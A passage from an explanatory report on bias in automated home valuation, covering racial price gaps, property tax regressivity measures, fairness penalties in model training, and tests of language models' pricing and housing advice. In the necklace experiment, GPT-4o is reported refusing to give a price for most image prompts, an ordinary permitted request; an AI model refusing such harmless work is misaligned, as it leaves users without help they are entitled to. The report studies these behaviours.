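| People buying a home to live in | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Investors relying on human judgement | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Investors using algorithms | too few purchases | no significant gap |

Algorithmic investors bought too few homes to produce most of this change directly. Raymond attributes it to competition, since other buyers have to offer more for a Black owner's house when such a firm might bid a fair price. The gap did not change significantly in counties that algorithmic investors did not enter. In the counties they entered, it narrowed mainly for homes whose records were already online, which were the homes these investors could value. Prices rose by about 5% for minority sellers and 2% for white sellers.

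Ranade cites this paper as evidence that valuation models can worsen disparities in Black neighbourhoods. Raymond found that a racial gap in prices nearly halved.

The original gap may have reflected unrecorded differences between the homes rather than prejudice. When Raymond compared homes on the same block, of about 30 households, the gap before digitization was only 2.9%, which suggests that exact location explains some of it. When Raymond used listing photographs for 35,000 sales to account for the homes' appearance, the gap fell only from 5.9% to 5.1%. But the photographs came from homes listed for sale when Raymond collected them, so some may show work done after the sale under study. The investors' profits are more convincing evidence that unrecorded differences don't explain the gap. If investors had been overpaying for homes in poor condition, they should have earned less on homes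 bought from minority sellers, and Raymond found no sign that they did.

These results are compatible with the Urban Institute's, because Raymond compared sellers within a neighbourhood, while the audits compared neighbourhoods. Like AEI's comparisons of buyers in the same area, Raymond's comparison would not detect a discount on every home in a Black neighbourhood. The study is good evidence that a buyer using software can ignore who is selling, but much weaker evidence about whether the software's valuations depend on who lives nearby.

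Slaughter, Brown and Weber (2024), in *The Impact of iBuying is About More Than Just Racial Disparities*, also found a smaller racial gap, but for a less encouraging reason. They studied instant buyers, companies such as Opendoor that use valuation models to make quick offers and then resell the homes. Their data covered about 50,000 property transfers from 2018 to 2023 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They took sellers' races from voter records and adjusted for more than 50 features of the home and neighbourhood.

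Individual buyers paid white sellers about $36,000 more than Black sellers for comparable homes, while instant buyers paid white sellers about $4,000 more. Black sellers gained little from the smaller gap. Compared with individual buyers, instant buyers probably paid Black sellers around $4,000 more and white sellers over $27,000 less. The gap also depends on the adjustments. When Slaughter and colleagues used the county's assessed values instead, individual buyers paid white sellers about $14,000 more than Black sellers, and instant buyers paid white sellers about $2,000 less.

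An instant buyer's offer can be lower than its estimate of the home's market value, because the company has to leave itself a profit and the seller may accept less for a quick sale. Equal offers therefore don't prove that the underlying valuations were fair. Slaughter and colleagues also found that instant buyers sold 36% of the homes they had bought from Black owners to institutional investors, compared with 17% of those from white owners. When owners sold directly, about 15% of homes went to institutions.

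Audits that compare automated valuations with sale prices are harder to interpret when algorithms influence those prices. *Dance with Algorithms* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2023) estimated that instant buyers raised local home prices by 4.1%. Published estimates may also affect prices. If a 1% change in Zillow's figure moves the sale price by 0.15%, as one unpublished study found, an estimate of $180,000 for a $200,000 home would lower its sale price by about $3,000, to $197,000. An auditor would then record an error of 8.6% instead of 10%, making the model look more accurate partly because its estimate had lowered the price.

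## What changes when a model gets more data or a fairness constraint

An audit of a finished model can find a gap between neighbourhoods but not which input caused it. Researchers who build their own valuation models can change one thing at a time, such as the data or the training goal, and see how the estimates change. Most of this work concerns property tax, because tax offices value every home in a county and a few publish their methods.

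### Measuring regressive assessment

Suppose one home sells for $100,000 and the tax office assesses it at $120,000. Another sells for $500,000 and the office assesses it at $450,000. The assessment is regressive because the assessment ratio (assessed value divided by sale price) is higher for the cheaper home, at 1.20, than for the more expensive one, at 0.90.

The usual summary of this pattern is the price-related differential, which compares two averages:

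mean ratio = (1.20 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 1.05

overall ratio = ($120,000 + $450,000) ÷ ($100,000 + $500,000) = 0.95

price-related differential = 1.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.11

The mean ratio counts both homes equally, while the overall ratio gives more weight to the expensive one. A differential above 1 therefore means that expensive homes have lower ratios. *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013), a voluntary standard from the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), sets an acceptable range of 0.98 to 1.03, so 1.11 counts as clearly regressive.

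The differential is easy to calculate, but a few expensive homes can distort it, as the Lincoln Institute's *Equity in Property Tax Assessments* (2024) warns. If an office assesses nine $100,000 homes correctly and one $5 million mansion at $4 million, the differential is 1.18, and that one error would make the whole county look badly regressive.

Chance differences in sale prices cause a subtler problem. Say two identical houses are each worth $200,000, and the office assesses both at that amount. One owner sells in a hurry for $180,000 and the other finds a keen buyer at $220,000. The ratios of assessment to sale price are 1.11 and 0.91, so the office seems to overassess cheap homes even though it made no mistake.

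Other measures reduce this second problem by ranking homes on a mixture of sale price and estimate. Price-related bias is the proportional change in the ratio each time a home's value doubles, so −0.05 means the ratio falls by about 5%. The vertical equity indicator compares the typical ratio of the most valuable homes with that of the least valuable. A draft of IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026) would make this indicator the preferred measure, with an acceptable range of −10% to 10%. The draft still needs the board's approval, according to IAAO's summary of changes (2026).

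### Adding data about homes and neighbourhoods

Smith and colleagues ran the largest study of what extra data does, using 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. They found regressive assessments in 98% of counties. They acknowledge that the measure behind this figure is biased toward finding regressivity, but that bias matters less when they compare two models on the same sales.

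In their first experiment, Smith and colleagues built two simple linear models for each county. One used three facts about each home, typically ones like construction quality, floor area and year built. The other used one to twelve more, depending on the county's records. In a second experiment, they tested whether census data about a home's block group (an area of roughly 1,200 people) could improve each county's existing assessments. The census data included income, education, age and unemployment, but not race or ethnicity. They left out the 17 states that cap yearly increases in assessments, and tested all the models on each county's most recent year of sales.

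| Data added | Counties tested | Significant change | Accuracy and fairness both improved | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More facts about the home | 2,059 | 908 (44.1%) | 907 (99.9% of those) | 1 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 (14.7%) | 229 (96.2% of those) | 9 |

When extra data made a clear difference, it almost always made the estimates both more accurate and less regressive, but often it had no clear effect. The census data improved both accuracy and regressivity in only 14.1% of all the counties tested, perhaps because many existing assessments already reflected location to some extent.

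Accuracy and fairness improve together because better data spreads out estimates that would otherwise stay too close to the local average. For two models with the same average estimate, Smith and colleagues' algebra (with prices as logarithms) gives:

gain in fairness ∝ increase in the variance of the estimates + fall in the mean squared error

Useful data normally makes both terms positive. Fairness gets worse only if the new estimates are more accurate but also much less spread out.

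Corrections that reach only some owners can also make assessments more accurate but less fair. A third home added to the first example sells for $500,000, but the office assesses it at $550,000. The owner appeals, and the office lowers the assessment to match the sale price. The price-related differential then rises from 1.05 to 1.06, because the owner of the $100,000 home did not appeal. In Cook County between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

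These results depend on how crude most current methods are. In a 2019 survey cited by Smith and colleagues, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models, and most of the rest used tables of standard values or comparables that staff picked by hand. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common in offices that already do well. Their data came from a commercial broker whose sales records are not fully representative, and no county issued tax bills based on their models. Cook County, which overhauled its assessments, has since cut taxes for owners in the bottom 70% of home prices by a total of more than $1 billion.

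### The same estimate in tax and in lending

Adding census data also lowered assessments, on average, in block groups where more than about 30% of residents are Black, and tended to raise them elsewhere. It lowered them in poorer areas and raised them in richer ones. Since the census data did not include race, the racial difference must have come from variables such as income and education.

A lower assessment means a lower tax bill, so Smith and colleagues count this as a gain for Black neighbourhoods. But a lender who used the same lower estimate would offer a smaller loan. In the earlier example of a town with a rich and a poor area, a model that ignored location valued every home at $250,000, and one that used location valued homes in the poor area at $220,000. For an owner there, the change would mean:

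| | Without location | With location | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | $250,000 | $220,000 | −$30,000 |
| Yearly tax at 1% | $2,500 | $2,200 | −$300 |
| Largest loan at 80% | $200,000 | $176,000 | −$24,000 |

Whether a status cue such as neighbourhood income harms an owner therefore depends on what the estimate is used for. The owner of an unrenovated home worth $200,000 has little to complain about, since the new estimate is closer to the home's true value. But although the model is now more accurate on average, it undervalues a renovated home worth $300,000 by $80,000, up from $50,000. That home's owner saves $300 a year in property tax but can borrow $24,000 less.

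Unlike the loan, the tax saving also depends on everyone else's assessment. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) explains that some places approve a budget first and then divide it by the total value of local property to get the tax rate. If every estimate in such a place fell by 10%, the rate would rise to compensate, so owners would pay the same tax but be able to borrow less.

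A model can pass a check designed for one use and still do harm in another. A tax office needs to check whether the model overvalues homes in Black neighbourhoods, while a lender needs to check whether it undervalues them. A company that sells the same model to both would have to report the direction of the model's errors as well as their size.

Smith and colleagues suggest that governments consider tying assessments to appraisals and sale prices. Owners want a low value for tax and a high one for a loan or a sale, so a single figure would give them less reason to push it either way. It would also end overassessment for homes that sell. But it would not help homes that neither sell nor get an appraisal, and a sudden tax increase after a sale could discourage people from moving. It would also leave low sale prices in Black neighbourhoods unchanged, and it would not settle whether those prices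 measure what the homes are worth.

### Training a model to be less regressive

An office that already has good data can change what the model is trained to minimize. Ordinary training reduces the average squared error, whether or not cheap homes come out too high. In *Achieving Fairness and Accuracy in Regressive Property Taxation*, Candogan, Han and Lu (2023) changed Cook County's 2022 model by grouping homes by the previous year's valuation and training a separate model for each group. With five groups, the cheapest fifth of homes has its own model, so the high prices of mansions no longer affect its estimates. Separate models could give very different values to homes just above and just below a cutoff, so the researchers blended them. They report that the resulting valuations were less regressive and more accurate. However, a badly wrong valuation last year could put a home in the wrong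 group this year.

In *Fair Property Tax*, Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the Cook County Assessor's Office, kept a single model and added a penalty to its training. Their baseline results show that a more accurate model can be more regressive. On sales from late 2023 and 2024 held back from training, LightGBM, the type of model the office uses, explained 89% of the variation in prices, compared with 80% for a linear regression. But its price-related bias was −0.091, compared with −0.016 for the regression (more negative means more regressive). The two models processed their inputs somewhat differently, so the type of model may not account for the whole difference. An earlier study by Liu, which they cite, found instead that Cook County's assessments became less regressive after the office adopted LightGBM, though the office improved its data at the same time.

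The direct version of the penalty targets the relationship between error and price:

training loss = average squared error + (ρ ÷ 2) × (covariance of error and sale price)²

Errors and prices are both on a log scale. If the model tends to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, the covariance between error and price is negative. The square of that covariance, weighted by the setting ρ, is added to the loss, so this pattern increases the loss.

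A second version, which Acevedo Villena and colleagues call the surrogate, gives more weight to homes at both ends of the market:

weight = 1 + ρ × (logarithm of the sale price ÷ central price)²

When ρ is 1, a home at the central price has a weight of 1, a home at half or twice that price has a weight of about 1.5, and one at a quarter or four times the price has a weight of about 2.9. Errors on homes far from the central price therefore count more in training. Both versions need the sale price only during training.

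The researchers trained on Cook County sales from 2016 onwards, with 95 inputs. For the surrogate version, the results on the held-back sales were:

| Model | Price-related bias | Price-related differential | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.016 | 1.042 | $90,092 |
| LightGBM, no penalty | −0.088 | 1.069 | $75,976 |
| LightGBM, ρ about 1 | −0.045 | 1.049 | $75,468 |
| LightGBM, ρ about 10 | 0.013 | 1.024 | $78,110 |
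| LightGBM, ρ = 100 | 0.042 | 1.010 | $82,094 |

A moderate penalty cut the price-related bias by 49%, and by 39% on sales from 2025. Its effect on accuracy depended on the measure. The share of price variation explained barely moved (from 0.893 to 0.897), and the average error in dollars fell slightly. But the error in log price, which gives a 10% miss the same weight on a cheap home as on an expensive one, rose by 3.1%, and by 1.7% on the 2025 sales. A stronger penalty brought the differential into the acceptable range but raised the average dollar error by almost 3%.

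The moderate penalty did little for the cheapest homes. In the lowest-priced thirtieth of sales, the typical estimate was still 1.53 times the sale price, so an owner whose home sold for $60,000 would pay tax on about $92,000. Some of these sales may have been bargains, which would exaggerate the problem, but a county-wide average can still hide large errors like this. With strong penalties, the surrogate also pushed estimates for some lower- and middle-priced homes well below their sale prices.

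Tests in eight other counties gave similar results. Both versions reduced price-related bias in every county, by 41% to 92%. The logarithmic error rose in every county, typically by 1% to 3% but by 11% in one case.

A much simpler correction did nearly as well as moderate versions of the direct penalty. It stretches the finished estimates away from the central price without retraining the model. If the central price is $300,000, a stretch of the size the researchers tested lowers an estimate of $150,000 to about $147,000 and raises one of $600,000 to about $611,000. That stretch cut price-related bias on the held-back sales by 25% and the average dollar error by 2.4%. Stretching the estimates enough to remove the trend completely raised the average error to $87,182.

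Aiming for zero on every measure would be a mistake. Sale prices include some luck, so even the best possible model will seem to overvalue homes that sold cheaply, as Acevedo Villena and colleagues show. A penalty strong enough to remove that pattern could push estimates for cheap homes below what they are worth. Their owners would then pay too little tax if a tax office used the estimates, but get smaller loans if a lender did, so a lender should not adopt a tax office's penalty without testing it again.

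Cook County has added the direct penalty to its public software as an option. The published results come from a separate research version and do not measure any effect on the assessments that owners receive.

### Constraints based on race

The penalties above use no data on who lives in a neighbourhood. In *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) tested methods that do. They trained six types of model on 232,057 homes in San Antonio, Texas, using facts about each home and nine years of census data on its tract. Race and ethnicity were not inputs. The models predicted the yearly percentage change in the local tax office's valuation of each home, not in its sale price.

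The researchers used two definitions of fairness. Independence means that predictions do not differ between groups of neighbourhoods. Separation means that predictions do not differ between those groups when the homes compared had the same actual outcome. Actual changes in value were almost the same in tracts with a non-Hispanic white majority and in other tracts, scoring 0.03 on an independence scale where 0 means no difference. Predictions differed more, scoring as high as 0.40. One of the more biased models relied heavily on local unemployment and the share of homes rented, both of which are related to race.

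The first remedy, Correlation Remover, adjusts the inputs before training so that none of them has a straight-line relationship with race or ethnicity. It brought no overall improvement, possibly because the models could still find more complicated relationships. The second remedy adds a fairness constraint to the training, and it improved the median independence score by about 23% and the median separation score by about 6%.

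Those medians hide large differences between models. For the grouping by both race and ethnicity, the constraint had these effects:

| Model | Gap between groups, before | After | Prediction error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| GRU | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.074 | 0.076 |
| LSTM | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
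| Random forest (decision trees) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| TabNet | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.082 | 0.068 |

The other four are neural networks. The fairness constraint reduced accuracy little or not at all, but it widened the gap a lot for TabNet and somewhat for the random forest. The lower errors may be a side effect of how the method sorts outcomes into bands before training. An office that applied this constraint without measuring the result could end up with a more biased model than it started with.

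Independence is a reasonable goal for yearly price changes that are similar across neighbourhoods, but a poor one for home values. Suppose homes in white areas sell for $300,000 and homes in Black areas for $200,000. A model that satisfied independence might value them all at $250,000. Black owners would then pay tax on 125% of their homes' sale prices, and white owners on 83%. Separation fits taxation better because it compares homes that sold for the same amount.

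### Why fairness by price and by race can diverge

Regressive assessment and racial inequality often occur together, because Black and Hispanic owners tend to have cheaper homes. But a model can pass a test for one and fail a test for the other. Take four homes:

| Home | Sale price | Assessment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black neighbourhood, cheap | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.10 |
| White neighbourhood, cheap | $100,000 | $90,000 | 0.90 |
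| Black neighbourhood, expensive | $300,000 | $330,000 | 1.10 |
| White neighbourhood, expensive | $300,000 | $270,000 | 0.90 |

The average ratio is 1.00 for both cheap and expensive homes, and the price-related differential is 1, but owners in the Black neighbourhood pay 22% more tax than owners of equally valuable homes in the white one. Acevedo Villena and colleagues' direct penalty would not narrow this gap, because the errors have no overall relationship with price. A tax can also be regressive without a racial gap. This would happen if an office assessed every cheap home at 120% of its price and every expensive one at 90%, and both groups owned the same mix of homes.

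Real assessments have some of both problems. Avenancio-León and Howard linked sales across most of the United States to the sellers' race and ethnicity, and compared owners who faced the same tax rates and got the same public services. Assessment ratios were 9.8% higher for Black and Hispanic owners together than for white owners, and 12.7% higher for Black owners alone. The typical minority owner paid an extra $300 to $390 a year in property tax as a result.

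Cheap homes explain only part of the gap. Among neighbourhoods with similar home values, overassessment increased with the Black or Hispanic share of residents at every price level, from the cheapest fifth to the most expensive. Avenancio-León and Howard found that assessments followed market prices well for features of the home itself, but responded too little to features of the neighbourhood. Buyers paid less for homes in some areas, and tax offices did not lower their assessments by as much. Census data can correct this kind of error, which a penalty based only on price may miss.

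Low sale prices for minority sellers could also have produced high ratios. Avenancio-León and Howard checked this by following homes that sold more than once, and found that Black and Hispanic sellers received 2% to 3% more than white sellers. This agrees with earlier work by Bayer and colleagues, but Raymond found that minority sellers in Georgia, Tennessee and the Carolinas received less for similar homes in the same neighbourhood. If minority sellers receive slightly more, the true assessment gap is larger than reported.

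Neighbourhood data cannot remove the whole gap either. Within a single block group, minority owners had assessment ratios 5% to 6% higher than their white neighbours', although most assessors probably did not know any owner's race. Appeals were part of the reason, and a fairer valuation model would not change who appeals. In Cook County, minority owners were less likely to appeal and less likely to win, and those who won typically got a smaller reduction.

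## Experiments on language and vision models

Researchers usually have to collect thousands of sales and retrain a conventional valuation model to see how it responds to a change in its data. Language models are much easier to test because they accept whatever photograph or description a user provides, so a researcher can change one detail, ask again and compare the two answers. Yet hardly anyone has used such matched-input tests to find out how status cues affect the price of a home, and the most detailed experiment on prices used a cheap necklace instead.

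### One necklace in four settings

For *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) photographed a chunky gold-coloured chain necklace, which cost $2.43 on the discount shopping site Temu, in four ways. In the first picture, Lee wears it with a tailored blazer in front of a wood-panelled wall. In the second, Lee wears it at a party under club lighting, and in the third, in a recycling yard with an open flannel shirt, a tie-dye shirt and a backwards cap. The fourth shows the necklace alone.

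In July 2026 Lee asked several models to estimate the price, opening a new session each time so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Four vision-language models gave enough estimates to compare: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. A fifth, the older GPT-4o, gave no price for 79% of the image prompts.

Lee ran about ten sessions for each model and photograph and took the geometric mean of the answers, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. One very high answer raises the geometric mean less than it raises the ordinary average. For estimates of $20, $20 and $160, the geometric mean is $40, compared with an ordinary average of $67.

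| Model | Estimate for the necklace alone | Formal ÷ alone | Yard ÷ alone | Formal ÷ yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $18.90 | 3.30 | 0.99 | 3.32 |
| GPT-5.6 | $31.00 | 1.96 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.5 | $33.10 | 1.87 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| Kimi K3 | $45.50 | 2.28 | 0.64 | 3.57 |

The formal photograph raised the estimate in all four models, by a factor of 1.9 to 3.3. The models otherwise differ too much to support a simple rule about wealthy surroundings. Claude and Kimi come closest to following one, since both priced the necklace more than three times higher in the formal photograph than in the yard. But GPT-5.6 gave its highest average estimate, $128.50, for the party photograph, more than twice its $60.90 average for the formal one. Grok's estimates rose whenever somebody was wearing the necklace, and the difference between its estimates for the formal and yard photographs could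 easily be due to chance.

### How much of a 43-fold overestimate comes from the setting

Lee had earlier publicised a much larger number. Kimi's average for the formal photograph was $103.90, about 43 times what the necklace cost. That multiple has two parts:

overestimate for the necklace alone = $45.50 ÷ $2.43 ≈ 18.7

effect of the formal setting = $103.90 ÷ $45.50 ≈ 2.28

18.7 × 2.28 ≈ 43

Only the 2.28 relates to clothes or background. Most of the rest may not be a mistake, because a photograph can't show that the seller charged $2.43, and Lee puts the normal retail price of such a chain at $15 to $40. Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok stayed within that range every time they priced the necklace alone, but Kimi did so in only 10% of sessions.

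A test on homes could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a chatbot values a $200,000 house at $260,000 from plain photographs, and at $286,000 after the owner stages the rooms. The second estimate is 43% too high, but staging added only 10% to the first, which was already 30% too high.

### Why a model might use the setting

A higher estimate for the formal photograph isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose that chains which look like this one cost either $20 or $200, and that the expensive kind makes up 25% of those worn with a blazer but 5% of those worn in a recycling yard. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart would do best to give the average for each setting:

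formal: 0.25 × $200 + 0.75 × $20 = $65

yard: 0.05 × $200 + 0.95 × $20 = $29

The formal estimate is 2.2 times the yard estimate, even though the model makes the best use of the information it has. The clothes are a proxy for the metal, as the neighbourhood was for renovation in the earlier example of rich and poor areas. Measuring how much of the real effect arises this way would require the prices of many necklaces photographed in both settings. Whatever the share, the model will tend to undervalue an expensive chain worn with work clothes.

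The largest effects are unlikely to be due to chance. For Claude's formal-to-yard ratio of 3.32, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.91 to 3.83. The smaller effects are less certain, because Lee made many comparisons without correcting for their number or registering them before collecting the data. Some averages are based on as few as five usable estimates.

The bigger problem is the experiment's narrow scope. Lee used one necklace and one wearer. The photographs also differ in clothing, background, lighting and pose all at once, so some of the apparent effect of formal dress may come from other details, such as wood panelling. No people priced the same photographs, so the experiment can't show whether the models are reproducing a human habit or are swayed much more than a jeweller would be.

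### Describing the setting, and telling models to ignore it

Lee also replaced the photographs with short written descriptions. This version included GPT-4o, which nearly always gave a price without an image, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that Lee tested only on text. In a separate set of sessions, Lee used the photographs but first told the model to disregard clothing and setting. The table gives each model's formal estimate divided by its yard estimate.

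| Model | Photographs | Photographs, told to ignore the setting | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 3.86 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 2.57 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.57 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| GPT-4o | too few prices | too few prices | 3.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | not tested | 2.24 |

All six models gave estimates more than twice as high for the formal description as for the yard description. Some of that difference may come from the jewellery, because the formal text mentions drop earrings and the yard text mentions hoops. Still, the result suggests that the association between status and price lies at least partly in language. Lee concludes that cropping or masking the picture would not solve the problem. That seems too strong, since cropping does remove any visual cues it cuts out, but it would not help when a listing describes the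 same luxury in words.

The instruction made a clear difference only to Claude, whose formal estimate was still 2.58 times its yard estimate. The changes in the other three models could have been due to chance. Lee also told the models that the photograph came from a company website or a personal social media account. No model's estimates changed significantly, though with so few sessions only a large effect would have shown up.

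Putting both photographs in one conversation shrank the gap much more. Claude's formal-to-yard ratio fell to 1.48 and GPT-5.6's to 1.10, probably because the first price served as an anchor for the second. Recognising the necklace can't explain Claude's smaller gap, because Claude didn't identify the two necklaces as the same one in any of its 24 sessions. When someone asks a chatbot about a single item, there is no earlier price to anchor the estimate.

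### The models' own accounts

After each estimate, Lee asked which visual cues the model had used. A keyword search found clothing, setting, lighting or something similar in 98% of Claude's answers, 96% of Kimi's, 80% of Grok's and 72% of GPT-5.6's. But such words also appeared in 40% to 90% of the answers about the necklace alone, where there were no clothes to mention. The search can't show which cues affected the price.

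At the end of the two-photograph sessions, Lee also asked three models whether a different outfit would have changed their price estimate. Claude answered yes in 24 of 24 sessions, GPT-5.6 in 43 of 62 and GPT-4o in 34 of 192. By then Lee had told them the true price and that both photographs showed the same necklace, which may have prompted some of the yes answers. GPT-4o had also refused to give a price in most of its sessions, so it often had no estimate to explain.

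### How accurately language models price homes

A model valuing a home can use far more information than one given a photograph of a necklace, including the floor area, the address and the prices of nearby sales. Geerts and colleagues found that example sales make language models more accurate, and they also compared the language models with other methods. These included a nearest-neighbour method, which interpolates between ten sales, and LightGBM, with and without map coordinates. The table shows the average percentage error, ignoring direction, when the language models received five nearby sales and five sales of similar homes.

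| Method | King County (Seattle area) | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 32% | 18% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 34% | 18% | 40% |
| Nearest neighbours | 21% | 32% | 26% | 38% |
| LightGBM without coordinates | 24% | 31% | 19% | 24% |
| LightGBM | 14% | 26% | 16% | 11% |

In King County and Barcelona, the two language models were more accurate than the nearest-neighbour method, so they did more than repeat the example prices. Everywhere except Beijing, they were about as accurate as LightGBM without coordinates. In Beijing, prices changed quickly and all the language models did badly. Giving the Llama model a short monthly report on the local market cut its error there from 40% to 33%.

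The King County and Beijing sales come from public datasets, so the models' training data may include some of them, which would make the results look better than they should.

Geerts and colleagues also asked each model which five features had mattered most. GPT-4o-mini's answers largely matched LightGBM's on features of the home itself, such as its size. But LightGBM relied heavily on location in every market, while GPT-4o-mini listed it in its top five only for Barcelona, even though the prompt contained the full address.

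The neighbourhood may still affect a language model's estimate. Half of the example sales came from nearby, so their prices already reflected the location. The model's list of what affected its estimate may also be wrong, since a model's explanation is just more text that it generates. A better test would be to change only the address.

Images give models some information about a neighbourhood's prices. Bieri and colleagues scored aerial views of US cities for how expensive they looked, then trained a LightGBM model across the cities. Its average error was about $250,000, which is far too large for valuing a single home but well below the $520,000 error from guessing at random.

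Some prompts tell the model to judge an area's social standing before estimating prices. *CityLens* (2025), a test of how well vision-language models interpret images of cities, includes a prompt for estimating a district's average house price from satellite and street-level pictures. The model has to list the visible features that might affect prices, summarise them as a "socioeconomic profile of the area", and then choose a figure. This is a reasonable way to estimate a district's average, but if it were used for a single home, it would lead the model to base the price partly on who lives nearby.

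### Advice on where to live

Most experiments on AI and housing test models' advice about where to live, not their valuations of homes. A model that links race to particular neighbourhoods might use the same link in a valuation, but none of these experiments shows that it does.

The first of these audits was a 2024 study of GPT-4 by Liu, So and colleagues. Samad and colleagues report that GPT-4 tended to direct Black and white people to neighbourhoods where their own group was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities. When the prompt didn't mention race, the recommendations were most like those for white people.

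Samad and colleagues asked seven models to recommend ZIP codes in four cities, in a test with three stages. The first prompt told the model to act as a local estate agent and stated only the buyer's race. The second added a preference, such as a quiet area with good schools. The third also told the model to infer the buyer's likely priorities and act on them. The researchers then measured whether the model favoured ZIP codes where more residents shared the buyer's race or ethnicity.

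Testing seven models in four cities gave up to 28 results for each group at each stage. The table shows how many were statistically significant. "Towards" means the model favoured areas with more residents of the buyer's own group, and "away" means it favoured areas with fewer.

| Buyer | Race only | With a preference | With inferred priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 towards | 6 towards, 2 away | 5 towards |
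| Hispanic | 5 towards, 1 away | 1 towards, 5 away | 1 towards, 4 away |
| White | 6 towards | 10 towards, 1 away | 10 towards |

Chance alone would produce one or two significant results out of 28, so the pattern is real, although most combinations of model and city showed no clear effect. The figures for white buyers are harder to interpret, because if a model recommends whiter areas to everyone by default, the correlation will appear even when the buyer's race has no effect.

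The clearest difference was in Chicago, among buyers with small children who wanted good schools, parks and a sense of safety and community. For Black families, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side, many with low incomes and high unemployment. For white and Hispanic families, and those whose race was not stated, they mainly recommended the North Side. When buyers asked to stay within budget and have a short commute, this pattern was generally absent outside Houston. The models probably rely less on racial associations when a requirement is concrete than when it uses a word like "community".

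There may be even less room for bias when models choose from a fixed list of homes. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, invented 150 New York renters and gave models 120 real listings for each one, with the rent, number of bedrooms and commuting time. Changing the cues to the renter's identity made no significant difference in 47 of 48 planned comparisons. In the other, mentioning a housing voucher slightly favoured the renter, leading Claude Opus 5 to suggest homes about $28 a month closer to the cheapest suitable rent. Another 105 comparisons, of the neighbourhoods around the recommended homes, found no significant differences.

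Lo points out that these results do not extend to open-ended questions, where earlier studies had found steering. The models were also newer than those Samad and colleagues tested, so either the list or the change in models could explain the difference. Running the new models on the old prompts would help show which.

Renters received equal treatment but poor advice. The recommended homes cost an average of $498 a month more than the cheapest suitable ones, compared with $261 for homes picked at random, although two thirds of the random picks failed to meet one of the renter's requirements.

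The way people write can also reveal their background. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, wrote each of 260 sentences in four varieties of English with the same meaning. They measured how likely ten openly available models were to use particular adjectives to describe the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. For a neighbour, negative adjectives were on average about 24% more likely after African American English than after Standard American English. For a tenant, the difference was only about 3%. After Nigerian Pidgin, the models were more than twice as likely to call a neighbour "foreign".

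These effects are hard to interpret. They were only modestly larger than those from a meaningless change, such as replacing a person who likes red with one who likes blue. Some opposite descriptions also became more likely together. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, raised the likelihood of a roommate being described as "loud" and also as "quiet". The experiment involved no recommendations or prices, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would value a home differently if the owner asked in another dialect.

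A developer can't show that a valuation model is fair by giving it a questionnaire on racial attitudes. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models a standard survey that psychologists use to measure racism. They also had the models recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users from 20 options in each city. Models with lower racism scores did not treat the two groups more equally and, if anything, treated them less equally.

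### Changing a person's name

A name alone can change a model's financial advice. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (*What's in a Name?*, 2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, using 42 prompt templates, including negotiations over the price of a car. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with racial minorities and women, and worst for those associated with Black women. Putting a relevant number in the prompt counteracted the bias.

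Bias in a model's negotiating advice would not necessarily appear in its appraisals. The model might value a house the same whoever is selling it, but predict that a Black seller would accept less. This bias about negotiation would also be discriminatory, even if the appraisal were unaffected.

Later tests suggest that name effects may have faded, or were never as general as they seemed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit that also reviews this research, describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 comparisons they planned in advance showed a significant effect of changing the name after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the applicants' demographics.

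Other cues could still have an effect. The same review describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signs of the same group often changed a model's answers in different ways. A model's valuation might not change with the owner's name but still change with the family photographs on the wall.

### Editing photographs of houses

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with pictures. They took 100 photographs of house exteriors, chosen from homes with similar prices, and prompted an image-editing model to make them more appealing while leaving the structure unchanged. They then showed the original and edited versions to nine vision-language models and asked which house to choose. They showed each model every pair in both orders, to rule out a bias toward the first picture.

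The researchers ran the same test on hotels, products and job candidates. Across all four categories, one round of editing a picture raised the probability that a model chose it by roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Among 154 people, the increase was about 0.26 to 0.32, so on average, simple edits influenced people and models about equally.

For houses, the edits mixed very different kinds of change:

| Typical edit | What it does to the evidence |
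|---|---|
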